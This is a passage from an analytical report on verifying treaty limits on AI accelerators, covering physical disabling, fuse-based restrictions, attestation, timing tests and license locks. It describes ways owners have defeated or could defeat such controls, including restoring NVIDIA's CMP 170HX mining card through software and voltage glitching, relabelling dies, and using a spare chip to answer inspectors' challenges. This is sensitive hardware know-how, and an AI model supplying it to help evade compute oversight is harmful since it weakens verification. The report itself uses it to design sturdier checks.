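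The cut would therefore have to be inside the package. Wires for the links run from the processor die through the interposer and the package's base to the solder balls underneath. In principle, a technician could drill or burn through the base where the link wires pass without cutting the wires for power, memory and the host. The chip would still work, but only on its own, whichever board it was mounted on. An inspector could see the hole, and an X-ray could show whether the wires ended there. To restore the links, the owner would have to move the die and its memory to a new base, with a serious risk of ruining both.

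Cutting the link wires is the most promising way to alter an existing chip, but it is speculative. The wires may be too close together to cut only some of them. Inspectors would also need the manufacturer's drawings to be sure that no link wire had survived, and NVIDIA would be as reluctant to share them as the Air Force would be to reveal its arming circuits.

An owner can also overstate the damage to a chip. Tom's Hardware's *Modders use jumper wires and a custom BIOS* describes an RTX 4090 that had lost the wires to one of its memory channels. The repairers loaded firmware that skipped the channel, and the card ran with 4 gigabytes less memory. Before the firmware was changed, an owner could have presented such a card to inspectors as dead.

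Cuts inside the die are the hardest to confirm. Engineers can sever a single wire with a focused ion beam, then use the same equipment to lay down metal and reconnect it. The narrowest wires on a modern die are tens of nanometers wide, too small to see in an X-ray scan with a resolution of 0.7 micrometers. To see the cut, an inspector would have to strip the die layer by layer, destroying it. Manufacturers can also switch circuits off without cutting anything, but outsiders later undid the factory restrictions on NVIDIA's CMP 170HX mining card.

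### Destroying the die

Breaking the processor die meets all three standards. It removes every capability at once, which makes it elimination rather than conversion. An inspector can see the result without instruments, and nobody can join the pieces back into a working die.

The break has to go through the silicon, not the solder or microbumps that join the accelerator's parts. START's rule for cutting up bombers likewise required cuts away from the joints. A die separated from its interposer might work again on a new one. A small hole in the die might not be enough either, because an H100 can run with some of its processing blocks disabled.

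Inspectors also need to know that they are watching the right die. Tom's Hardware's *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* reports that a repair shop found a cheaper processor with false markings in a card sold as an RTX 4090. An owner could similarly relabel an old die, hand it over for crushing and secretly keep a working accelerator. Checking the serial number would not help much. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that basic serial numbers are unreliable when an owner wants to cheat.

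Inspectors could test a working chip's speed, keep it in view and then watch workers break it. If a chip has already failed, they could instead measure the die and compare an X-ray of the package with one from a genuine chip. To pass as a failed chip, a fake would need a large die with the right arrangement of memory around it, which costs much more than a false label.

### Accounting for the removed parts

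Each memory stack that an owner removes intact could go into another accelerator. If an owner took four stacks from each of 10,000 accelerators that had eight, the 40,000 removed stacks would be enough for 5,000 new accelerators. The treaty would thus have encouraged the owner to collect a scarce component.

High-bandwidth memory has been a bottleneck for Chinese chipmakers in particular. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that China had stockpiled 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated that Chinese manufacturers could produce enough memory in 2026 for about 600,000 more accelerators comparable to the H100. A government that could make processors but not enough memory would value the stacks salvaged from converted chips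 more than the chips themselves.

Small errors in the accounts would matter too. If inspectors traced 99 percent of those 40,000 stacks, the missing 400 could equip 50 accelerators. Scher and colleagues' draft allows only 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An unexplained store of stacks would not prove cheating, because owners have a legitimate reason to keep spares. Patel and colleagues describe memory failures as the leading cause of breakdowns in data-center graphics processors.

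Destroying the stacks would be simpler than tracking them, and the draft's ban on salvage also supports destroying them. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* shows that a laboratory can extract a stack from a current accelerator, though the laboratory then cut the stack up for study and didn't need it to work again. Inspectors could require every removed stack to be cut up in a similar way, much as the Air Force destroyed the B-1B's nuclear pylons. An owner might also drill through the stacks while they are still in the package, provided the drill does not crack the interposer. Each layer gets its power and signals through the layers beneath it, so a hole from top to bottom should disable the whole stack.

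Connectors are not worth accounting for, because an owner who gave up the originals could order more. The Open Compute Project's standard lists the part numbers of its connectors, which the American company Molex makes.

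## Does a blown fuse permanently remove a capability?

A blown fuse stays blown, but the owner may still regain use of the circuit it disabled. In *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card*, the hardware researcher Kate (2026) describes restoring disabled parts of an NVIDIA card by blowing more fuses, because some fuses on that chip cancel restrictions that others impose.

Fuses would otherwise suit a treaty well. An owner could disable an accelerator in place without opening the package, and inspectors would not have to track loose memory stacks afterward.

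### How a chip stores a permanent bit

The electrical fuse in modern chips dates from the early 2000s. Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer (2002) made theirs from a narrow strip of silicon coated with silicide, a compound of silicon and metal. A strong current pushes the coating's atoms along the strip, an effect called electromigration, until the strip conducts poorly. A sensing circuit measures the strip's resistance and reads a low value as 0 and a high one as 1.

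Before that, manufacturers cut fuses with a laser. Kothandaraman and colleagues point out that the laser's wavelength, about a micrometer, limited how close together the fuses could be, and that a laser cannot reach them once the chip is in its package. Laser fuses needed clear space around them and usually a cavity to catch the debris, according to *Product specific sub micron e fuse reliability and design qualification*. With electrical fuses, a manufacturer could repair a chip after packaging it.

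Blowing an electrical fuse takes very little time. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007) describes an IBM fuse memory of about 4,000 bits with a programming time of 20 microseconds at 1.5 volts. At that speed, programming every bit one at a time would take less than a tenth of a second.

Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, and a high voltage creates a permanent conducting path through it. *Defense-in-Depth* (2019), a paper on protecting chip designs from theft, describes antifuses made from ordinary transistors, in which the voltage punctures a thin oxide layer.

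Both devices are meant to change irreversibly, but engineers had to find materials that stayed changed. Early nickel-chromium fuses sometimes grew back after blowing. Today an engineer might bridge a blown fuse with a focused ion beam. This would require opening the package and working on one chip at a time, so an owner with thousands of accelerators would look for an easier way.

### Why working chips contain disabled circuits

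Chipmakers need fuses partly because large dies rarely come out perfect. The A100's die, the GA100, has 128 identical processing blocks. If each block had an independent 4 percent chance of a defect, all 128 would work on only about one die in 190 (0.96^128 ≈ 0.005). But practically every die would have at least 108 working blocks, which is how many NVIDIA switches on in an A100. The manufacturer tests each die and uses fuses to turn off the faulty blocks, along with enough good ones to leave 108 on in every A100. Engineers call sorting dies this way "binning".

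Ernicke explains in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the same fuses let a manufacturer turn off working circuits to make a cheaper product. Some manufacturers have charged customers to turn the circuits back on. In 2010 Intel offered a low-end Pentium processor with part of its fast memory switched off and charged $50 for a code that turned it on.

A defective block is unusable whatever the state of its fuse, but a good block keeps its capability because the fuse only controls access to it. This difference matters for a treaty because an owner converting a working accelerator would mostly be disabling good blocks.

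### Fuses that cut and fuses that record

A fuse can cut off a circuit directly. Its output is wired to a switch that supplies a processing block with power or with the clock signal the block needs to operate. Once the fuse has blown, the switch stays open. Because no program controls the switch, nobody can restore the block by changing one.

More often, a fuse only records a setting. When the chip starts, a controller reads the fuses and copies their values into registers, small data stores that other circuits use. Firmware finds the entry for a particular block and leaves that block off. An attacker who defeats the controller, the registers or the firmware can therefore turn the block back on without altering the fuse.

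Recording fuses work well for some purposes. The Nintendo Switch, a game console, uses them to keep owners from going back to old firmware with known security holes. Later updates blow more fuses, and old firmware won't run if too many are blown. Blowing another fuse can only reduce the number of firmware versions the console can run.

A chip behaves the same with either kind of fuse until somebody attacks it. An inspector would need the manufacturer's circuit drawings to tell which kind it has.

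### The CMP 170HX as sold

NVIDIA built the CMP 170HX on the GA100 die and launched it in September 2021 for mining Ethereum, a cryptocurrency whose calculations needed fast memory but little of the arithmetic that AI uses. According to Ernicke, the 8-gigabyte version carried five memory stacks totaling 80 gigabytes, so its owner could use only a tenth of the memory in the package.

NVIDIA also switched off many of the processing blocks. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX 8 GB* lists 70 blocks with a total of 4,480 shaders, the units that do ordinary arithmetic, and lists 6,912 shaders for the A100. The full die has 8,192.

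*All GB/s without FLOPS*, a review whose author bought the card for physics simulations, has the most detailed measurements of it in its original state. In tests from 2023, the card managed only 0.39 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers (FP32) when using fused multiply-add, an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Separate multiplications and additions ran at 6.3 trillion per second, which is full speed for 4,480 shaders at 1.41 billion clock ticks per second. Fused multiply-add counts as two operations, so it should have reached 12.6 trillion. NVIDIA had therefore slowed that instruction to a thirty-second of its proper speed and left the simpler ones alone. Because most scientific and AI software relies on fused multiply-add, this made the card nearly useless for such work.

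The restriction was easy to avoid in at least one program. The reviewer changed two lines of a fluid simulation so that it no longer used the slow instruction, and its speed rose from 27 to 90 percent of an A100's. An inspector who ran the standard version of that program would have seriously underestimated what the card could do.

The link to the host computer carried only 0.85 gigabytes per second because the chip was restricted to the oldest and slowest version of the link, and because NVIDIA had left small capacitors off the circuit board, which disabled 12 of the 16 lanes. The card also had no fast links to other accelerators.

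NVIDIA signs its firmware cryptographically, and the reviewer therefore thought it unlikely that owners could remove the limits by modifying it.

### What owners got back

In the summer of 2026, software restored most of the card's memory and arithmetic speed. Kate's hardware attack, published on November 10, restored more.

| | As sold | After software | After Kate's attack | Retail A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
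| Usable memory | 8 GB | 64 GB | 80 GB on nine of ten cards | 40 or 80 GB |
| Processing blocks on | 70 | 70 | 120–126 | 108 |
| FP32 operations per second | 0.39 trillion | 12.6 trillion | 22.8 trillion | 19.5 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per second | 42 trillion | 171 trillion | 358 trillion (calculated) | 312 trillion |
| TPP | 670 | 2,740 | 5,730 (calculated) | 4,992 |

The 64-gigabyte figure is well supported. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* also reports it, and adds that a version of the card sold with 10 gigabytes reached only 40 gigabytes.

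The arithmetic speeds after the software change have a weaker source. They come from a July 2026 test of eight rented cards, which a member of NVIDIA's developer forum reposted in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)* without naming the tester. The speeds are believable because they fit the hardware. The FP32 speed of 12.6 trillion operations per second is exactly what 4,480 shaders should deliver. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, the cards reached 171 trillion operations per second, about 85 percent of the theoretical maximum for the tensor cores in 70 blocks.

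*NVIDIA CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026) reports a better-documented test by Kate, who measured 50.1 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a card with only the software change. Her test did not use the tensor cores, so it cannot confirm the figure of 171 trillion. But her result matches the maximum that TechPowerUp lists for the shaders in 70 blocks, which is evidence that those blocks were running at full speed.

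The card's original TPP of 670 could be too low, because the 2023 review did not test every tensor-core mode. The altered card's 2,740 is a measured speed, whereas the A100's 4,992 is a theoretical maximum. The altered card's theoretical maximum, with 70 blocks, is about 3,230, or 65 percent of the A100's.

The score of 5,730 assumes that the tensor cores in all 124 blocks on one of Kate's cards run at full speed. In her shader test, such a card reached 85.9 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 72.5 trillion for a retail A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that the card's reputation for beating an A100 rests on this one benchmark. Still, one would expect this result from a chip with 15 percent more working blocks.

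### What a treaty would have missed

Under the U.S. export thresholds of October 2023, the original card was outside both controlled tiers. With a TPP of 2,740 and a die of 826 square millimeters, its performance density would be 3.3, which is enough for the lower tier, though the exemption for chips not meant for data centers might have applied. With a TPP of 5,730, it would be in the upper tier, alongside the A100.

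The effect would be larger under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. If inspectors had accepted the card's original specifications, an owner could have kept 160 cards in an unmonitored cluster, because at 8 gigabytes each they would just reach the draft's memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes. Fully restored, those cards could have up to 12,800 gigabytes of memory and about 58 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, compared with the draft's computing limit of 16.

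### Which restrictions held

The software did not switch the disabled blocks back on. If it had, the FP32 speed would have risen above 12.6 trillion operations per second. The software also did not make the last 16 gigabytes of memory accessible.

Arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers (INT8) also stayed slow. An A100 does INT8 operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the eight altered cards did them at about a quarter of the 16-bit speed, or 44 trillion per second. Developers often use INT8 to run compressed models, but the slowdown had little effect on the cards' users because they could use a different form of compression, recommended by the tester, that relies on 16-bit arithmetic.

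The narrow host link remained because software cannot supply missing capacitors. It would have seriously hindered training, but it was much less of an obstacle to running models. In the same test, eight cards ran a model with 744 billion parameters at 30 tokens per second by passing small intermediate results from one card to the next. Soldering on the missing capacitors was not hard, and some forum members bought cards that already had them added.

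Kate's attack gave access to the disabled blocks and the rest of the memory. It also restored the fast links between accelerators, whose loss was the restriction most relevant to large-scale training. Her published output shows two cards joined by 12 of these links. Popular AI notes that using them, or the faster host link, can require further work on the board.

Only genuine defects still limited the cards. Kate's tenth card had just 64 gigabytes of functioning memory, and two to eight blocks on each die stayed off because they were faulty.

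These results cast some doubt on the usual account, repeated by Tom's Hardware, that NVIDIA made the cards from dies that failed the A100's quality standards. Nine of Kate's ten cards had all their memory, and her dies had more working blocks than an A100 needs, though they may have failed some other test. Ernicke concludes that nobody can tell from her results whether NVIDIA disabled a given part because of a defect or to protect sales of the A100.

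### What restoration cost

The software was free and required no soldering. Kate's method needs a small circuit board with $8 to $10 of parts, according to Leong (2026), in *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU*. Ernicke reports that the method can take one to 48 hours of repeated attempts, and a mistake can ruin the card. One hobbyist succeeded in nearly 15 hours with help from AI coding tools, according to Popular AI, while some other owners failed while programming the fuses.

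At 15 hours each, 10,000 cards would take 150,000 hours. A government could shorten that considerably by working on many cards at once, since a machine can make the repeated attempts that take up most of the time. It would lose some cards, but might accept that loss.

Prices showed how much the restrictions had lowered the card's value. One forum member remembered it selling for $200 before the software appeared and $600 on the day it did. Another later put the average eBay price at $1,300 or more.

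### How far the lesson goes

NVIDIA restricted the CMP 170HX to stop A100 customers from buying mining cards instead, not to satisfy a foreign inspector. The restrictions worked for almost five years, and NVIDIA had little reason to spend more on protecting a discontinued product. The case therefore doesn't prove that every fuse is weak, and Kate's results apply only to the GA100.

However, that die went into nearly 20 products, including the A800, the export chip that NVIDIA said could not be programmed to go faster. Kate worked on mining cards, so her results don't show that anyone can speed up an A800, but they make NVIDIA's assurance harder to rely on. They also make it more plausible that somebody modified the second-hand A100s on the Chinese market that had 124 blocks switched on.

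The attack does not seem to have required exceptional talent, because Kate writes that another security researcher found the same vulnerability independently. She also writes that she told NVIDIA's security team before publishing.

The mining card was in one respect an easier case than a treaty would be, because NVIDIA wanted the restrictions to last and the people who removed them worked without its help. Under a treaty, the country restoring its chips might be the manufacturer's home country, which could order the company to hand over the circuit drawings, secret test commands and firmware signing keys. A fuse that only records a setting offers little protection against a government that can have new firmware signed, but one that cuts off the circuit directly would still work unless the manufacturer had built in a way around it.

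### What a sturdier fuse would need

Kate's main recommendation is that "a blown fuse should always induce a more restrictive state". More formally, let F be the set of fuses that have blown and C(F) the set of circuits the chip can use:

if F₂ includes every fuse in F₁, then C(F₂) must not include any circuit that is missing from C(F₁)

On a chip that follows this rule, an attacker who can blow any fuse can only reduce the chip's capabilities. The GA100 does not follow it, because blowing certain fuses re-enables circuits.

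Blowing a fuse can also restore a capability. Manufacturers use fuses this way to repair packaged chips, for example by replacing a faulty section of memory with a spare one. Treaty fuses would therefore need a separate bank that no repair entry could override.

The chip should also stay restricted when it misreads a fuse. If an intact fuse means "allowed", a controller that misreads a blown fuse as intact will switch the circuit on. A designer could avoid this by giving each circuit two fuses. The manufacturer would blow fuse A at the factory to enable the circuit, and the owner would later blow fuse B to disable it. The circuit would run only if the chip read A as blown and B as intact. A fault that made every fuse look intact would leave the circuit off, and once B had blown, blowing another fuse could not turn the circuit back on. An attacker would have to falsify the reading of B without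 changing the reading of A, which is harder but still possible.

*Defense-in-Depth* argues for several independent layers of protection, because a scheme with only one layer fails once an attacker gets past it. On an accelerator, one fuse could cut the power to the tensor cores and another could disable the fast links, so restoring the chip for large-scale training would take two successful attacks.

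None of this can help with existing accelerators, because their fuse circuits are part of the silicon. Their owners could blow only the fuses that the manufacturer provided. New designs would take several years to replace the old chips, and manufacturers would have to agree to the changes long before any treaty needed them.

### Reading a fuse

The simplest way to read a fuse is through the chip's own controller, whether or not the report is signed. But Kate's attack worked by interfering with that controller. The labels on a card are no better as evidence, since the restored cards in her published output still have the mining card's device number, next to a memory size of 80 gigabytes.

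An inspector can also examine the fuse itself, but doing so destroys the chip. *Defense-in-Depth* describes stripping the die down to the fuses and using a scanning electron microscope to see whether each one is blown. An antifuse built between two layers of wiring is harder to check, because this microscope images only the surface. The inspector would have to cut a thin slice of the die and use a transmission electron microscope, which passes electrons through the sample. Inspectors could do this to a few chips from a large batch, but not to any chip the owner wanted to keep.

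Engineers who design fuses to hold secret keys want it to be hard to see whether a fuse has been blown, but an inspector needs to see it easily. *Implementation and Analysis of Stable PUFs Using Gate Oxide Breakdown* (2018) recommends storing data partly in "soft" breakdowns of the oxide layer, which look much like undamaged oxide under a microscope. An ordinary antifuse uses only "hard" breakdown, which is easier to detect. A treaty fuse should use hard breakdown or a broken strip, and should sit where an inspector can examine it with a microscope.

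Optical probing might leave the chip intact. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so a laser shone through the back of a running die can reveal the values in its registers. The inspector would have to remove the heat sink and know which registers to examine. Unlike a picture of the fuse, this method shows the setting the chip is using. But the same equipment can read secret keys, so an owner who let foreign inspectors use it would be trusting them with the security of every similar chip.

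To confirm that a chip is still restricted, an inspector would have to read the whole fuse memory and learn from the manufacturer what every entry does. On Kate's cards, the fuses that originally restricted the chip are still blown, so an inspector who checked only those would wrongly conclude that the restrictions were still in force.

A full reading of the fuses would expose a restoration like Kate's, because the owner cannot repair the extra fuses afterward. But it would not detect the software method, which alters no fuses. Popular AI describes that change as reversible, so an owner could install it for a training run and remove it before the inspectors arrived.

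## Can a chip prove electronically that it is disabled or locked?

An H100 can produce a signed report about its identity and firmware through a process called attestation. If such a report could reliably show that the tensor cores were off, inspectors could check thousands of accelerators over a network without opening any of them. NVIDIA's current reports do not list which circuits work, and a verifier has to trust the company for most of the information they do contain.

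A lock instead makes the chip stop working unless it keeps receiving permission from someone other than its owner. Nobody has yet built the most detailed design for such a lock into an accelerator.

### How attestation works

Cloud customers use attestation to check a rented chip before they send it confidential data. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process on an H100, partly by intercepting its exchanges with the driver, the software through which the host computer controls the chip. It has five steps:

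1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key into fuses on the chip. Each chip has a different key, which only a security processor inside the chip can read. NVIDIA also signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
2. At start-up, the chip checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware. It also measures the firmware by calculating a hash, a short number that changes if anybody alters the code. It combines the secret key with some of these measurements to make a second key, which signs the reports.
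3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before. The reply has to include this number, so the owner cannot send a report recorded before a restoration.
4. The chip returns a signed report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a setting.
5. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case the owner supplies a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the others. It then compares the hashes with a list of expected values that NVIDIA publishes.

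If a hash does not match the list, the chip fails the check.

### What NVIDIA's reports cover

According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a verifier learns the chip's model, its unique identifier and the versions of its firmware and driver. It also learns whether secure start-up and debugging are on, and whether the challenge and the hashes match. *GPU Claims* has no entry for the number of working processing blocks, the amount of memory or the chip's speed. The latest version has an optional entry for the interfaces between the chip and the switches that join accelerators together. This entry could help show that a chip has fast links, but a report without it would not show that the links are gone.

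The reports cover only some fuses, and outsiders do not know which ones. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* includes fuses among the signed measurements, without specifying which. An earlier version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu et al., 2025) described the chip as measuring specific security fuses set at the factory. The 2026 version mentions firmware measurements instead.

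The best evidence that disabled hardware can affect a report comes from NVIDIA's repairs of some chips of the H100's generation, which blow fuses to permanently switch off faulty memory channels. This changed the measurements, so repaired chips began to fail attestation although nobody had tampered with them. NVIDIA told customers to install a newer driver, which accepts the repaired chips. A verifier therefore cannot tell from a pass with the new driver whether a chip has all its memory channels.

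NVIDIA could probably make the reports more useful by adding a readable list of the fuse settings and what each one does. But the software fix for the CMP 170HX mining card altered no fuses, so such a list would still have shown the card as restricted unless the report also covered what the software had changed.

The attestation report would not cover a limit applied by the driver. The user who started the forum thread had loaded a modified driver on the host computer, and the check still passed. According to the reply, NVIDIA's attestation checks the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip but not the driver itself.

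An inspector could not easily compare the report with the chip's settings, either. Gu and colleagues tried to read about 4 million register locations on an H100 from the host computer. In ordinary mode, 8 percent of them returned a value other than zero or an error. In the secure mode that attestation supports, only 0.02 percent did, because the chip hides most of its registers to protect customers' data.

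### Whom the verifier has to trust

NVIDIA certifies the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the expected hashes and runs the service that revokes certificates. This arrangement works for a bank that rents accelerators from a cloud company, because NVIDIA has no reason to help the cloud company deceive the bank. It works much less well for a treaty, because the manufacturer belongs to one of the parties.

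Suppose the United States disabled 10,000 H100s and China had to verify this. Washington could order NVIDIA to sign firmware that switched the tensor cores back on and to add the firmware's hash to the list of expected values. The chips would then pass every check. If China owned the disabled chips, NVIDIA would have no motive to help it cheat, but Washington could tell the company to revoke the chips' certificates, which would make chips that really were disabled look suspect. With Huawei's accelerators, the two countries' positions would be reversed.

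American policy already affects which checks NVIDIA applies to its chips. As its chief executive prepared to answer questions in Congress about export controls, the company said it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify the location of their chips, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make location checks mandatory. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him such checks were feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Although these measures enforce export law openly, a foreign government could reasonably conclude that Washington can influence what NVIDIA's security functions do.

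The verifier also has to trust that each chip's key is still secret. Researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from trusted hardware, and Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that breaking such protections can be cheap. An owner who had a chip's key could answer the challenges from an ordinary computer while the accelerator did something else.

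According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), designers of commercial security systems do not plan for every physical attack. Under a treaty, though, the most likely attacker is the chip's owner, a government that can keep the chip in its own laboratory for as long as it likes. The standard adds that some protections on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, depend on the host processor. So the verifier may have to trust that processor's maker as well.

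*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that depends less on the manufacturer. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold each accelerator and a separate security processor. The processor's full design would be published, and all parties could monitor its supply chain. If somebody broke into the enclosure, the system would erase its secrets and blow many fuses on the accelerator to disable it permanently. China could check the published design, but it would still have to establish that the factory had followed it.

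### Why a slow result proves little

Inspectors could time the chip on a test instead of relying on its reports. For example, they could have it multiply two square grids of numbers with 32,768 rows each, which takes about 70 trillion operations. An H100 at full rated speed would need about 71 milliseconds. If its owner had permanently disabled half the tensor cores, it would need at least 142 milliseconds.

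An answer after 71 milliseconds would show that the chip, or another one helping it, still had its full speed. An answer after 142 milliseconds would fit a disabled chip, but also a fully working one whose owner had lowered the clock speed for the day. In general:

measured speed ≤ speed the chip can reach

A timed test therefore shows only the minimum a chip can do. Because a treaty limit is a maximum, the test can expose a violation but cannot establish compliance. Even without deception, a poorly chosen program would give a low result, as the unmodified fluid simulation did on the CMP 170HX.

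Location checks work better because an owner has to reply quickly to prove that a chip is nearby. NVIDIA's optional version uses the chip's confidential-computing functions and measures delays in network communication, according to The Decoder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains that such checks rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the device can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. A slow reply shows only that something caused a delay, and an owner who wants a working chip to look disabled can delay the reply deliberately.

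### Keeping a chip's capacity occupied

One way around this problem is for inspectors to fill the chip's memory with their own data. If they know how much memory the chip has and can prove that their data fills most of it, the owner can use only what is left.

Monfared and colleagues tested four ways of measuring how busy an accelerator is without trusting its keys, firmware or host computer. They used an H100 and a T4, a smaller and older NVIDIA chip. In each test, a verifier sends a fresh challenge, then checks whether the answer is correct and how long it took.

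| Test | What the chip has to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | Try many inputs until one gives a hash below a target | Solving times varied widely, but rose when a language model was also running |
| Repeated squaring | Square large numbers many times, with each step needing the previous result | Times were steadier and rose almost in proportion to the number of steps |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large grids of numbers on the tensor cores | Larger language models caused longer delays |
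| Memory test | Calculate hashes using random data stored in the chip's own memory | Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host's memory |

The verifier can check the matrix puzzle without an accelerator. It can multiply the grids by a few random columns of numbers and see whether the results agree, a method the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. With the five rounds of checking that Monfared and colleagues used, this takes roughly 2,000 times fewer operations than multiplying the two grids together.

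The memory test is the most relevant to a limit on chips. The researchers filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's 80-gigabyte memory with random data and sent challenges at random intervals of up to two minutes. To free that space, an owner would have to move the data to the host computer's slower memory, and the next reply would be late. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters, it did not fit beside the test data, so part of the data spilled into the host's memory and the delay was clearly visible.

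This test used little extra power and hardly slowed a model that fitted into the remaining memory. The other three ran continuously, used noticeably more power and took up memory that the model might have needed. Switching an accelerator off would be less wasteful than making it run matrix puzzles to prove that it is not training a model.

But the inspectors must know the chip's total memory to work out how much is free. On most of the CMP 170HX cards that Kate tested, inspectors who filled the advertised 8 gigabytes would have left another 72 gigabytes for the owner to use. The test is therefore weakest on a chip whose owner claims to have disabled some of its memory.

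A second accelerator could also answer the challenges. Monfared and colleagues use tiny rounding differences in a chip's arithmetic to identify its model, but this method cannot distinguish one H100 from another. They accept this because they want to know whether a certain type of chip did the work. Under a treaty, though, an owner could use a spare H100 to answer the challenges while training on the declared one.

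The study does not specify how late a reply must be before inspectors should treat it as a violation, and it does not measure how often the tests would raise false alarms. If 10,000 chips each received an average of one challenge a minute, they would face 14.4 million challenges a day, and even a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce about 14 false alarms daily. Monfared and colleagues present their measurements as statistical signals, not as proof.

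Even a perfect version of this method would not convert the chip, because its owner would get the full memory back as soon as the challenges stopped. The method could help inspectors supervise registered accelerators that are still working, especially if the inspectors did not trust the manufacturer.

### A lock that needs a license

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into an accelerator's die. Each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or routing data. It would also store the number of further operations it will permit, which would reset to zero each time the chip powers on.

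To raise the allowance, the block generates a random 128-bit number. The owner passes this number to an outside authorizer, who signs a license for it with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to the allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops and the chip's calculations go wrong.

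The owner cannot reuse an old license because it is valid only for an old number. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵. The chip is designed to stop by default because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in a hidden, shielded building with no internet connection.

The lock would take up little space on the chip. Checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, which brings each block to roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

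This arrangement would avoid two weaknesses of existing chips. Kate could restore the mining card by attacking a single controller, but an attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits on Petrie's chip without damaging the operations they control. The main type of block also contains no secret, so an owner who took one apart would find only the public key, which can check licenses but not create them.

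A state that makes its own chips would be harder to stop. Petrie mainly considers a secret project to unlock 10,000 or more chips on a budget of about $1 billion, and treats a government as a more ambitious case. A manufacturer working for its government could leave some circuits outside the lock, or wire in an extra key. Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout, then taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the layout.

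Inspectors would have to rely on that audit because they could not confirm the lock by testing a chip. An accelerator that stops when its license runs out might still be able to run without one. Once inspectors had confirmed the design and the factory's work, though, they would not have to examine every chip so closely.

Petrie's basic design stops the whole accelerator, so a locked chip could not run even a small model. For a conversion, a designer could put the blocks only in the fast links, so that the chip could still work alone. Petrie suggests that later versions might issue licenses only for approved tasks. Ansari describes another scheme from the research organization RAND, in which a chip without a license drops to 1 percent of its performance. An H100 would then have a TPP of about 158, and an owner would need 1,600 of them to reach the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in Scher and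 colleagues' draft.

A simpler, related lock already works in a laboratory. In *WADJET*, El-Hadedy (2026) put a gate in front of a small accelerator on a reprogrammable chip, so that the accelerator would start only jobs approved by a separate device. In tests with a language model, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 jobs that El-Hadedy had changed or sent a second time. It added about ten microseconds to the start of each job. But El-Hadedy tested one gate rather than thousands of blocks, and leaves physical attacks out of scope. The operator must also be unable to reset the gate, because a reset erases its key and its record of used approvals. A treaty could not assume that an owner in possession of the hardware would be unable to reset the gate.

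### Licenses with several signatures

*Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) points out that whoever holds the signing key controls the chip. The lock would be worthless to the other side if the owner's government held the key, but giving the other side the key would let it switch off the owner's accelerators at any time.

A license could instead require signatures from several parties. Petrie and colleagues' 2024 proposal uses this rule for updates to the security processor's firmware: at least *k* of *n* authorized parties have to sign. Any *k* parties can then approve an update, and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one by refusing. Applied to licenses, the rule would work as follows:

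| Signatures required | Parties needed to unlock a chip | Parties needed to keep it locked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |

The best rule depends on what the lock is for. Requiring both countries' signatures would suit a chip that should never train a large model again, because its owner could not restore it alone. It would be dangerous for accelerators that a country uses every day, because the other country could stop them by withholding its signature. Requiring three of five signatures, with three of the signers neutral, would prevent either country from acting alone, but the two countries would have to find neutral signers they both trusted.

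Petrie and colleagues recognize that the authorized parties might use compulsory updates to impose ever stricter rules. They suggest letting an owner switch permanently to a basic set of rules, such as a limit on the number of connected chips, that no later update could tighten. For a treaty, this option could be more acceptable than a license that the other party might refuse to renew.

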